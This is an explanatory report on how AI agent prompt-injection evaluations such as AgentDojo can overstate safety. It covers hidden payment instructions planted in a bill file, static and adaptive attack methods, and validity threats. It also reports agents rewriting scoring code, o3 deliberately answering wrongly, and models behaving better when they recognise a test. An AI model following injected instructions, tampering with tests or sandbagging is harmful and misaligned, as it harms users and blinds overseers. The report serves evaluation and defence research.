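# Incidental protections and confounds that make AI safety evaluations look better than they are

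## How an agent safety test works and how it can be passed for the wrong reason

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. Because an agent can send money, delete files and run programs, developers and government institutes test how it behaves when somebody tries to turn it against its own user. They usually report the percentage of attempted attacks that worked. A low percentage may mean that the agent has good defences, but a weak system can also look safe because the attack never reached the agent, the agent wasn't capable enough to carry it out, the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual, or the scoring program failed to detect the damage.

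### A bill with an instruction hidden in it

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the bill in a file called bill-december-2023.txt. The model itself only produces text. It runs inside a program called the scaffold (some papers call it a harness). Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Agentic Security* that the scaffold gives the model its tools and memory and controls whether the work continues for another step or ends. The model writes a request to open the file, and the scaffold opens it and adds the contents to the model's input. The model then writes a second request that names a recipient and an amount, and the scaffold makes the transfer.

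Now suppose an attacker can edit the file. They add a few lines, signed with the user's name, asking the model to first make a separate transfer to another account. If the model mistakes those lines for a request from its user, the attacker gets the money. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in data the agent will read while doing its user's task. The text the attacker adds to the file is called the payload.

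The weakness arises because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the file all reach the model as one continuous sequence, as Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Special markers show where each part begins, but nothing in the model's architecture keeps the parts separate. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by staff of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes this as the latest form of an old problem in computer security, the lack of a clear boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

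A dishonest bill is not necessarily an injection, though. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) base the distinction on what the biller has the authority to decide. A biller may set the amount on its own bill, so a changed amount is ordinary data manipulation. Text on the same bill that gets the agent to hand over a password exceeds the biller's authority, so it is the kind of attack these tests are for.

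To measure how often such attacks work, testers use a second program, the test harness, which sets up an imitation bank, plants the payload, runs the agent and scores the result. The score should be based on the state of the bank, not on the agent's account of what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may announce a booking at the end of its run, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also stresses that a test of an agent evaluates the model and the scaffold together, so the same model may score differently in another scaffold.

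### AgentDojo, the standard design

The bill comes from AgentDojo, which Wang and colleagues call the most popular benchmark (a shared set of test tasks) for indirect prompt injection. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four simulated workplaces: an office suite with email, calendar and cloud drive, a Slack messaging system, a travel agency and a bank. Each has user tasks, such as paying the bill, and injection tasks, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace. It can look up which tools a user task requires and plant the payload in what those tools return, so an agent doing the task should come across it. The standard payload is an "important message" that appears to be from the user and contains instructions to do the attacker's task first, then return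 to the original one.

After each run, a piece of code compares the state of the workplace before and after. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred code to a second language model acting as judge, since an attack that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. They report three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it solves the user's task correctly despite the payload, with no harmful side effects.
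- The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of pairs in which the code finds the attacker's goal achieved.

Utility scores are a partial check on a low attack success rate (ASR), because an agent that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but completes no tasks.

Papers sometimes cite different sizes for the benchmark because it has grown. The 2024 paper has 629 pairs. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, count 949 in version 1.2.1. All of the added pairs come from the office suite, Workspace, which went from 6 injection tasks to 14.

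| Workplace | User tasks | Injection tasks, 2024 | Pairs, 2024 | Injection tasks, v1.2.1 | Pairs, v1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 35 | 949 |

Staff at NIST, the US standards agency, contributed some of the new tasks, which involve stealing user data in bulk. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a public page documenting a reimplementation of the benchmark, differs slightly from the table. It lists 20 user tasks for Slack, but the 105 pairs that Peng and colleagues count require 21.

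These pair counts affect the overall attack success rate (ASR). Peng and colleagues ran the standard attack on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, before giving it any defensive training. The attack succeeded in 67.6% of Slack pairs, 11.8% of Workspace pairs, and 26.7% of all 949 pairs. Weighting the same four suite rates by the 2024 pair counts gives about 34%, if the older Workspace tasks are as hard for the attacker as the newer ones. The agent would then look safer on the new version only because the benchmark added pairs in Workspace, where attacks succeed least often. A similar change may explain a gap that Inspect Evals reports for one snapshot of GPT-4o, whose ASR was 47.7% in the original results and 31.4% in the reimplementation, while its benign utility stayed at about 69%. The reimplementation also handles the agent's tool calls with its own code, which could also explain the gap.

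### Structural and incidental protection

A parent can keep medicine from a two-year-old by putting it on a high shelf or locking it in a cabinet. Either way, a parent who counted poisonings over a month would find none. But the shelf works only until the child grows tall enough or climbs on a chair to reach it, while the lock works for a child of any height, as long as nobody leaves the key in it.

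A structural protection has an identifiable mechanism that still works when the attack, the agent's skill and the surroundings change. An incidental protection is a property of the test, or of the agent's present limits, that prevents or hides harm without being a defence. For example, if an agent garbles the attacker's account number, the money does stay in the bank, but it would be a mistake to expect the same result next year or from a better agent.

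AgentDojo tests a simple structural defence called the tool filter, in which the model chooses the tools it will need before it sees any untrusted data. If the task is to summarise some emails, the model keeps only the tool for reading email, so no payload can make it send one. The filter reduced GPT-4o's attack success rate to 7.5%. More elaborate designs, such as CaMeL, take this isolation much further. The tool filter has known limits: it cannot help where the tools for the user's task also suffice for the attacker's, as in 17% of the test cases, or where the model cannot plan its tools in advance. Nobody can list such limits for an agent that is safe because it is clumsy, since that protection ends whenever the agent improves.

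### Four steps from payload to recorded harm

For a test to record a successful attack, four things have to happen in order. The harness must deliver the payload and the agent must read it (call this R). The agent must follow the instruction (F). It must complete the attacker's goal (G). And the scorer must record the success (S). The recorded attack rate is then a product of conditional probabilities:

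$$\text{ASR} = P(R) \times P(F \mid R) \times P(G \mid R, F) \times P(S \mid R, F, G)$$

Each factor is a rate among the trials that got through the previous steps, so the steps do not have to be independent. The formula assumes that the test records no harm where none occurred and that the agent reaches the attacker's goal only by reading and following the payload. If the scorer raises false alarms, they add to the recorded rate and the product no longer equals it.

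Faults in a test can also make an agent look less safe than it is. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) examined a test suite that judged attacks by which tool the agent had called. Many scenarios used the same tools for the user's task and the attacker's, so the scorer marked correct behaviour as a successful attack. Peng and colleagues warn of a related fault in tests that search the agent's answer for a telltale word, because a model may quote the malicious instruction without obeying it. The bill task also has a fault that counts against the agent. In an example from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the payload replaces the details of the bill, so an agent that ignores the attack still cannot pay. This report covers the faults that make agents look safer than they are, which a developer has less reason to look for.

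In an invented example of 1,000 trials, the agent reads the payload in 900 and tries to follow it in half of those, or 450. Because it is not very skilled, it completes the attacker's goal in only a tenth of those attempts, or 45, and the scorer catches nine in ten of these, or about 40. The recorded rate is the product of these four rates, 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 4%. If the agent became skilled enough to complete the goal nine times in ten and nothing else changed, the recorded rate would rise to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 36%, even though the agent would be just as likely to follow the payload as before. In practice, a better model might also read more files or be warier of odd requests, so an upgrade would rarely change only one factor.

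The final percentage does not show which factor was low. Here are four imaginary tests that would all report roughly 4%:

| What holds the rate down | Reads | Follows | Completes | Scorer records | Recorded rate | Harm that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is clumsy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.05% | 4.5% |
| The payload seldom arrives | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.05% | 4.5% |
| The scorer misses most harm | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.05% | 40.5% |
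| The agent seldom obeys | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.65% | 4.05% |

In the third test, the attacker already succeeds four times in ten. Only the fourth test appears to show a defence working, but a badly written payload or a model that recognised the test could produce the same figures.

Published results are ambiguous in the same way. In the first AgentDojo experiments, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash had almost the same attack success rates, 11.3% and 12.2%. Without attacks, Opus solved 67% of the user tasks and Flash 36%. Debenedetti and colleagues observe that weaker models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection has worked. WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, later directly measured this gap between following an injection and completing the attacker's goal. Lack of skill probably explains more of Flash's low rate than of Opus's, but the two attack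 rates are not enough to confirm this.

Testers can do better by measuring the steps separately. Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, used a two-factor version of the formula. They planted an instruction to run a script in open-source code repositories and asked a coding agent built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to explain each codebase. They defined ASR as reachability (the share of sessions in which the agent opened the file with the payload) times compliance (the share of those sessions in which it then ran the script). The script was trivial to run, so following the instruction and completing it were nearly the same. When the payload was in the main README file, ASR fell from 44% in the simplest codebases to 26.5% in the most modular ones. Reachability changed little, from 92% to 86%, while compliance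 dropped from 48% to 31%. In another experiment, they buried the payload in source files at different depths. ASR fell from 38% to 24% between the second and third directory levels, a similar drop, but compliance stayed at about 40%. The agent was opening the file less often, so an attacker could recover the loss by choosing a file that the agent was more likely to open.

Other researchers hold the first step fixed or take it out of the calculation. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) studied attacks that plant false information in an agent's stored files. It loaded some of the poisoned text before the session began, which made the first step certain and allowed the second to be measured alone. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a test of agents that operate phone apps, excludes every run in which the agent lacked the skill to reach the payload. Using that denominator for the second row of the table,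 where the payload seldom arrives, would turn 4% into 40.5%. Two papers that report an "attack success rate" may therefore be measuring different quantities.

The last factor needs checking as much as the others. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo*, version 0.1.15 of AgentDojo fixed a check that could, in some edge cases, mark an injection task as failed even though the model had carried it out correctly. Each such error would have made the agent look safer than it was.

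A real defence can lower any of the first three factors. A filter can remove the payload before the agent reads it, training can teach the model to disregard it, and restricted tools can prevent the agent from achieving the attacker's goal. Accidents can also lower these three. Lowering the fourth protects no one, because the harm has already happened by then. The later sections cover these factors and the accidents that can lower each one.

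## Kinds of threat to the validity of a safety test

An attack success rate can be accurate and still lead people to a false conclusion about the agent. Psychologists and education researchers have long studied this problem in their own tests, and they call it validity. *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), a chapter of a standard textbook on experiments, defines validity as the approximate truth of an inference. It opens with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve mathematics problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that Hans was responding to subtle cues from researchers about when to start and stop tapping, so people had counted the taps correctly but were wrong to infer that he could do arithmetic.

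### Four kinds of validity

Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, distinguished two kinds of validity. Internal validity is about whether a treatment made a difference in this particular experiment, and external validity is about which other people, settings and measurements the effect extends to. Cook and Campbell expanded the scheme to four kinds in 1979, and Shadish and colleagues revised the definitions in 2002. The list of specific threats also grew, from 12 in 1957 to 33 in 1979 and 37 in 2002, according to *Methods*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist.

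Applied to a test of an agent's defence, the four kinds become these questions:

- Statistical conclusion validity: is the attack rate reliably lower with the defence than without it, and by how much?
- Internal validity: did the defence cause the drop, or would the rate have fallen anyway?
- Construct validity: do the "attacks", the "agent" and the "harm" in the test deserve those names?
- External validity: would the rate stay low with another attacker, model, scaffold or workplace?

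Suppose a developer adds a filter that scans incoming files for hidden instructions. Attacks succeed in 10 of 100 trials without the filter and in 4 of 100 with it, and the developer announces that the filter protects users from prompt injection.

The statistical evidence for the filter is weak. If the trials are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about −1 to 13 percentage points, so the filter may have done nothing. Trials that share a task also tend to succeed or fail together. AgentDojo's banking suite combines 16 user tasks with only nine attacker goals, so its 144 pairs provide less information than 144 unrelated attacks would. And if attacks had succeeded in only 1 of 100 trials without the filter, even a perfect filter could have lowered the rate by just one point. This is a floor effect, in which the baseline is so close to zero that a defence has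 almost no room to show an improvement.

Developers often want to show that something does not happen, which is harder than showing that it does. For such cases, Shadish and colleagues advise researchers to first decide how large an effect would matter, such as the maximum acceptable harm, and then run a study large enough to detect it. A developer who could accept an attack rate of 1% would need about 300 independent trials with no successes to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower.

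Even if the reduction is real, the filter may not have caused it. The textbook *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (2002) defines an effect as the difference between what happened under a treatment and what would have happened to the same subjects without it. Medical researchers can only approximate the untreated outcome, because the same infant cannot both follow a diet and not follow it. Agent testers can come much closer by resetting the imitation bank and running the same model again without the filter. Repeated runs will average out the randomness in the model's output.

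That advantage disappears if anything else changes between the runs. If the developer also switched to a newer model, the model is a confound, a second factor that could explain the result. A new version of the benchmark is also a confound. Campbell and Stanley list changes in the measuring instrument or the scorers as a threat to internal validity, and AgentDojo's growth creates this threat when scores are compared across versions. Some developers report one attack rate for one agent, without an undefended run for comparison. Campbell and Stanley call this design a one-shot case study, and it gives no grounds for attributing a low rate to any defence.

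The announcement also used the words "users" and "prompt injection". If the trials contained one stock message in one imitation bank, "prompt injection" is too broad a term for what the filter stopped, which is a problem of construct validity. Whether the filter would also work in a hospital's email system, or against an attacker who knows about it, is a question of external validity. The two are closely related, and Reichardt argued in 2008 that they are equivalent, but *The Campbellian construct validity* (2024) rejects that view. In practice, a construct error is a wrong description of the result the testers already have, while an external error is a wrong prediction about new conditions.

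Strengthening one kind of validity can weaken another. *Your Agent, Their Asset* loads the poisoned text before the session begins. This gives a cleaner measure of whether the agent obeys the text, but it doesn't show how often such text would reach an agent in ordinary use.

### Tests that are too narrow or measure something else

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) names two ways a test score can fail to match the concept it is meant to measure. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out part of the concept. For example, a benchmark that hides instructions only in emails leaves out web pages and calendar invitations. Construct-irrelevant variance means the score varies with something outside the concept. For example, a test of mathematical knowledge that is full of long word problems also measures reading.

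Irrelevant variance can make a test too easy as well as too hard. Messick's examples of irrelevant easiness are a clue in the format of a question and a reading passage that some pupils already know. In agent testing, a model that recognises the imitation bank has found a clue in the format, and a model trained on AgentDojo's "important message" is like a pupil who already knows the passage. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, warn of "benchmaxxing", or fine-tuning models on the formats and environments of benchmarks. They suspect that knowing how benchmarks generally work could raise a model's score even on questions it has never seen.

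Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores on a school test, as when a pupil cannot read the question, but raises them on a safety test. An agent that cannot operate the payment tool gets a better safety score because the attacker's transfer fails along with the user's.

Whether clumsiness is irrelevant depends on what the testers want to measure. Messick makes the same point about mathematics, where skill in explaining ideas may be irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but is part of "mathematical power" as the US council of mathematics teachers defines it. An agent's skill doesn't affect whether it obeys strangers, but it does affect how much damage the agent can do today. So a 4% rate from a clumsy agent may estimate present damage well but obedience very poorly.

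### A score is valid for a purpose

Nobody can certify a benchmark as valid in general if the same score can be good evidence for one claim and bad evidence for another. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, therefore applies the term "valid" to how people interpret and use a score. He asks testers to write out their reasoning from the score to the decision, which he calls the interpretive argument, and to collect evidence on its most doubtful assumptions.

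For the filter, the company might reason that because attacks succeeded in 4 of 100 trials, the agent rarely obeys hidden instructions. It might then conclude that the agent will rarely obey them in customers' inboxes, and so can be allowed to send payments without asking. The first inference is justified only if the payloads arrived and the agent was able to act on them. The second is justified only if real attackers are no better than the simulated one. The decision about payments also depends on how much money a successful attack could cost, since a single one could empty an account. If the company used the same figures only to choose between two filters, it would need fewer assumptions, but it would still need to know that stronger attacks would not reverse the ranking.

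Some researchers object to using "validity" this broadly. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the word has come to cover two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for using it. Shadish and colleagues similarly disagree with Messick's inclusion of the social consequences of testing in validity. They would call studying those consequences evaluation of the test, and they warn that people with political power could otherwise decide what counts as valid. Cizek's separation seems right for safety tests. More trials can show whether attacks succeed 4% of the time, but they cannot settle whether 4% is acceptable for an agent with access to a bank account.

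### Threats found in agents' logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, brought this tradition to the records of what agents do during tests. They read hundreds of logs from prominent benchmarks and checked the faults they found against reports from CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research. They then grouped the faults and compared the groups with older theory. Two groups matched Campbell and Stanley's internal and external validity, and a third had no counterpart there:

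- Internal validity, the link from score to capability. Agents get inflated scores by finding the answers online or altering the scoring code, and deflated ones when tools are missing or the grading is too strict.
- External validity, the link from capability to usefulness in the real world. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code fixes that passed SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software bugs.
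- Safety evaluation, the link from capability to safe deployment. A good overall score can conceal costly acts, such as refunding a customer more than double the correct amount.

They illustrated the scheme on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers under a written policy. Half of its 50 tasks had faults, such as an answer key that broke the policy. After they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that the agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score also hid a difference that matters for safety. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but simulated customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy.

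"Internal" has a different meaning here than it does for Shadish and colleagues, who expressly deny that internal validity is about whether researchers measure what they think they measure. In their scheme, a faulty answer key is a problem of construct validity. So is much of the third group when a test is supposed to measure safety, because a score that ignores harmful acts leaves out part of what safety means.

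The scheme also needs care because it starts from capability scores. Kirgis and colleagues report that Transluce, a research lab, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. Missing packages make an agent look weaker than it is in a capability test, but they could make it look safer in an injection test.

Kirgis and colleagues note in a footnote that the category of a threat can depend on what the testers claim to measure. Suppose a token budget, which caps how much text an agent may process, cuts the agent off in the middle of a cyberattack. If the testers want to measure its general ability to carry out such attacks, the cap threatens internal validity. If they claim to measure only this model with this scaffold and budget, the score is accurate, but it may not predict how the agent performs when someone pays for more tokens. The difference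 could be large, since one analysis the paper cites found that performance on cybersecurity tasks was still rising at 50 million tokens.

### Sorting the accidents

The table sorts the accidents that can make a low attack rate misleading into the four kinds of validity threat described in 2002. It applies when testers want to claim that an agent, or its defence, resists attack.

| What happens in the test | Kind of threat | Reasoning |
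|---|---|---|
| The attacks are weak | Construct | The test leaves out competent attackers |
| The model has trained on the attack texts | Construct | The score reflects familiarity with those texts |
| The attacks are static | External | The rate may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the defence |
| Each attack gets one try | Statistical conclusion | A single run can easily miss an attack that works one time in five |
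| The payload often fails to arrive | Statistical conclusion | Partial delivery of a treatment shrinks its measured effect |
| The attacker's goal is impossible in the test environment | Construct | The score would be zero however the agent behaved |
| The model recognises the test | Construct or external | The answer depends on the claim, as explained below |
| A test setting, such as a step limit, prevents the harm | External | The protection may disappear under other settings |
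| A model provider's own filter blocks the attack | Internal | The testers credit their defence with the provider's work |
| Several protections operate at once | Internal | The testers may credit the wrong one |
| The agent is clumsy | Construct | The score moves with skill as well as resistance |
| The scorer misses harm or counts errors as safe behaviour | Construct | The recorded outcome no longer matches the harm |
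| The benchmark changes between two runs | Internal | The change could explain the drop |
| The undefended rate is already near zero | Statistical conclusion | No defence can visibly lower it |

The row on test recognition fits two kinds of threat, and the older literature supports both classifications. Campbell and Stanley describe pupils who know they are in an experiment and treat the procedure as clues to what the experimenter wants. They call this a reactive arrangement and classify it as an external threat, because the pupils don't behave as they would in an ordinary classroom. In Messick's scheme, a clue that lets someone give the right response for an irrelevant reason is a fault in the measurement itself.

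Which classification applies depends on what the testers claim. If they say only that the agent obeyed 4% of the hidden instructions in this test, they are correct, but they would be wrong to expect the same from an agent that does not think it is being tested. If they say that the agent is disposed to ignore hidden instructions, the score is already a bad measure of that disposition. Testers can address the external problem by making the test look more like ordinary use, and the construct problem by measuring how often the model recognises the test and comparing its behaviour when it does and when it doesn't.

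### Limits of a scheme designed for human subjects

The main benefit of the taxonomy is that testers must state a claim to use it. They cannot classify the token budget or the model's recognition of the test as a particular kind of threat until they write down what they want to conclude.

A classification of threats is much less useful for discovering faults. Shadish and colleagues describe their lists as heuristic aids and accept that researchers can rule out only the threats they know about. In their experience, critics identify most threats after a study is finished. Kane adds that an interpretation can be challenged in endless ways, so testers who only respond to objections may end up addressing only those of the loudest critics. Kirgis and colleagues found the faults they report by reading logs, and the categories came afterwards.

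Shadish and colleagues recommend asking how a suspected fault would apply in this case, whether it is plausible as well as possible, and whether it would push the result in the observed direction. The question about direction can save a lot of work by ruling out some faults early. For example, a scorer that raises false alarms cannot explain a low attack rate. The question about plausibility is less reliable in security. Testers might reasonably dismiss a payload in an obscure configuration file as far-fetched, but an attacker who learns that the agent reads the file will put one there.

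The agent may also work against the test. Social scientists have some experience with subjects who guess the purpose of a study, and Campbell and Stanley recommend hiding the experiment where possible. They praise a 1958 study by Page, in which 74 teachers rolled a die to decide which pupils would get written comments on a returned exam. Apparently none of the 2,139 pupils noticed that they were in an experiment.

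Unlike Page's pupils, an AI agent can sometimes rewrite the marking scheme. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit in which agents injected code through configuration files to change test results, and achieved exploitation rates of 100% on benchmarks including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. They conclude that testers must treat a security benchmark as a system under attack and make it more secure than the target inside it. Their argument is strongest for tests of hacking skill, because cheating on them uses the ability they are meant to measure. An agent in an injection test has less obvious reason to tamper with the scoring, but it could still adjust its own behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues quote an example in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because performing too well would count against it.

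Random assignment, which Shadish and colleagues give as a leading example of good experimental design, does not solve this problem. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will do so with or without the filter, so both attack rates will be low and comparing them will reveal almost nothing about the filter.

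## Attacks that are too weak, too old or tried only once

Whether an agent follows a hidden instruction depends partly on how the attacker words it. The second factor in the formula, the chance that the agent follows a payload it has read, is therefore specific to the payloads tested. A tester who writes better payloads, or tries each one more often, will usually measure a higher attack rate on the same agent.

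### What a fixed attack measures

Many benchmarks use static attacks, written before the defence under test was chosen. AgentDojo's "important message" attack, for example, has been public since 2024. A tester who sees an agent ignore it can't conclude that the agent ignores hidden instructions in general, because another wording might work, and a real attacker will look for one that does.

Training on published attacks can make them a poor test of whether a model resists new ones. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of files that contain published attacks and rewards it for ignoring them. The developer wants the model to learn that only the user gives orders. But the model could earn the same reward by learning to recognise features that the published attacks share, and it would then still obey an instruction in a file that lacked those features. The published attacks would almost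 never succeed in either case.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that the defences they tested have a common fault. These defences check whether a text resembles known injections, when they should check whether the agent's next action serves the user's task. Adding more machine-written attacks to the training data may not help much, because an automated attacker that finds one successful approach tends to keep reusing it.

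Researchers who study image classifiers had the same problem in the 2010s. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels slightly, and usually finds the changes by computing a gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the output. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues showed that some published defences had only made the gradient useless to standard attacks, an effect they called obfuscated gradients. Altered pictures that fooled the classifiers still existed, and attacks adapted to the defences found them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later study broke 13 image defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

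CAISI demonstrated the problem for agents in January 2025. It tested an agent built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. With colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI staff wrote new attacks using a random part of AgentDojo's Workspace tasks. They then measured the attacks on Workspace tasks they had set aside, so they could not have fitted the attacks to those tasks. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. The agent was the same throughout, so the 11% was low mostly because the existing attacks were old.

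### Attacks that adapt to the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker runs a payload against the defended system, scores the result, uses the score to write a better payload, and repeats. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences this way, some designed to stop injections and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. They computed gradients, trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, had a language model rewrite payloads in an evolutionary search, and held a contest with over 500 human participants. The original evaluations of most of the defences had found attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and the team checked by hand that the successes had not merely fooled the scorer.

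One of the 12, Meta SecAlign, is a model trained to ignore instructions in data. The success rate of attacks against it on AgentDojo rose from 2% to 96%, as one would expect if training had taught it to recognise a style of attack. Another, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. The automated search beat MELON 76% of the time with no knowledge of how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Even these automated attacks miss some weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues compared the search with human contestants on a subset of scenarios, and the search succeeded in 69% of them while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

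AutoDojo's attacker needs far fewer resources. In each of only six rounds, a language model takes a ranked list of the payloads tried so far, proposes reasons why some failed and writes a new one. Its input includes how many runs each payload hijacked, but not which defence is installed or what the user asked for. The attacker still raised the attack success rate against most of the defences that had stopped the static attack.

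| Study | Agent or defence | Fixed attack | New or adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Spotlighting, which marks off untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Ma and colleagues | PIGuard, a filter, on GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | DataFilter, a filter, on GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 33.4% |
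| Ma and colleagues | ProtectAI, a filter, on GPT-4o-mini | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| He and colleagues | Average across defences on Qwen3-4B | 21.7% | 41.8% |

The rise in the last row may partly reflect the choice of cases. He and colleagues tested the static attacks on 420 cases, but to save money they tested the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable.

An adaptive attack's success rate also depends on the attacker. PIGuard let through 28% of attacks in AutoDojo but 71% in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, whose attacker could see the filter's confidence score and attacked a different agent. And an adaptive attack can be weaker than a static one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls by fixed rules. Static attacks succeeded 4.2%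 of the time and a hand-written adaptive attack 2.6%. Progent may well be hard to beat, since it does not depend on recognising the attacker's wording, but one hand-written template is little evidence of that, as Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge. Testers should run both kinds of attack and report the higher rate.

Better training can make models more robust to attack. Nasr et al. note that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when developers generated fresh attacks against the current model throughout training, and even then only to the kinds of attack used in training. He et al. trained agents on attacks from an automated attacker that earned extra reward for unfamiliar approaches. Each of the six adaptive attacks they then tried succeeded less than 10% of the time, though an attack they didn't try might do better.

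### How far the newest models have outgrown old attacks

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every new model gets a near-perfect score. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that static injection benchmarks became saturated in mid-2025, at least for frontier models. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence installed, so any defence added to that model would appear to work. The same attack still works on other models, including the Qwen3.6-27B that Peng and colleagues tested.

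Attacks written by people stay effective longer, but they also weaken over time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to cause the harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues report that by late 2026, attacks reused from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

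CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. The old attacks most worth keeping are therefore those that beat robust models. A tester who reuses attacks collected from last year's weaker models should expect a low success rate on this year's models, whether or not a competent attacker could get through.

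Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a stronger attacker to test whether the newest models are really resistant. Sixteen AI agents in eight teams share notes and a ranking of the best payloads, and together they can try up to 320 payloads on each of 100 scenarios. When the agents ran on any of three Gemini Flash models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios through the first 150 tries, so a tester with only these weaker attackers would have reported an attack success rate of zero. When the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, the target model resisted in 87 scenarios after 150 tries and in 66 after all 320.

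The 34 failures do not mean that an attacker could do serious harm a third of the time, because the researchers had switched off the protections that Google runs outside the model. They also chose harmless goals, such as logging a blood pressure reading during a tutoring task, since a model might refuse a harmful instruction because of the harm but still be willing to take orders from a stranger. In a separate test, they left the outside protections on, used a weaker attacking model and allowed about 25 tries per scenario. This attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

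### The same text in a different place

An attack can also be too narrow because it always reaches the model through the same channel. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested identical payloads on 13 models in AgentDojo, placing them either in a tool's output or in the description of the tool given to the model, and kept everything else the same. Gemini 3 Flash followed 8.8% of the payloads in tool outputs and 74.6% of those in descriptions. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, following 54.9% in outputs and 6.8% in descriptions.

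Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order when the payload moved between tool outputs and tool descriptions. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half the pairs would change order, so a ranking based on tool outputs is a very poor guide to which model is safer against poisoned descriptions. For most models, though, testing only outputs did not hide much risk. The higher of a model's two rates exceeded its output rate by a median of 1.4 percentage points, but by 65.8 points for Gemini 3 Flash. Two defences, spotlighting and repeating the user's instruction, also helped much more against poisoned outputs than against poisoned descriptions. An attacker needs control of a tool to poison its description, so these results matter most for agents that connect to tools made by strangers.

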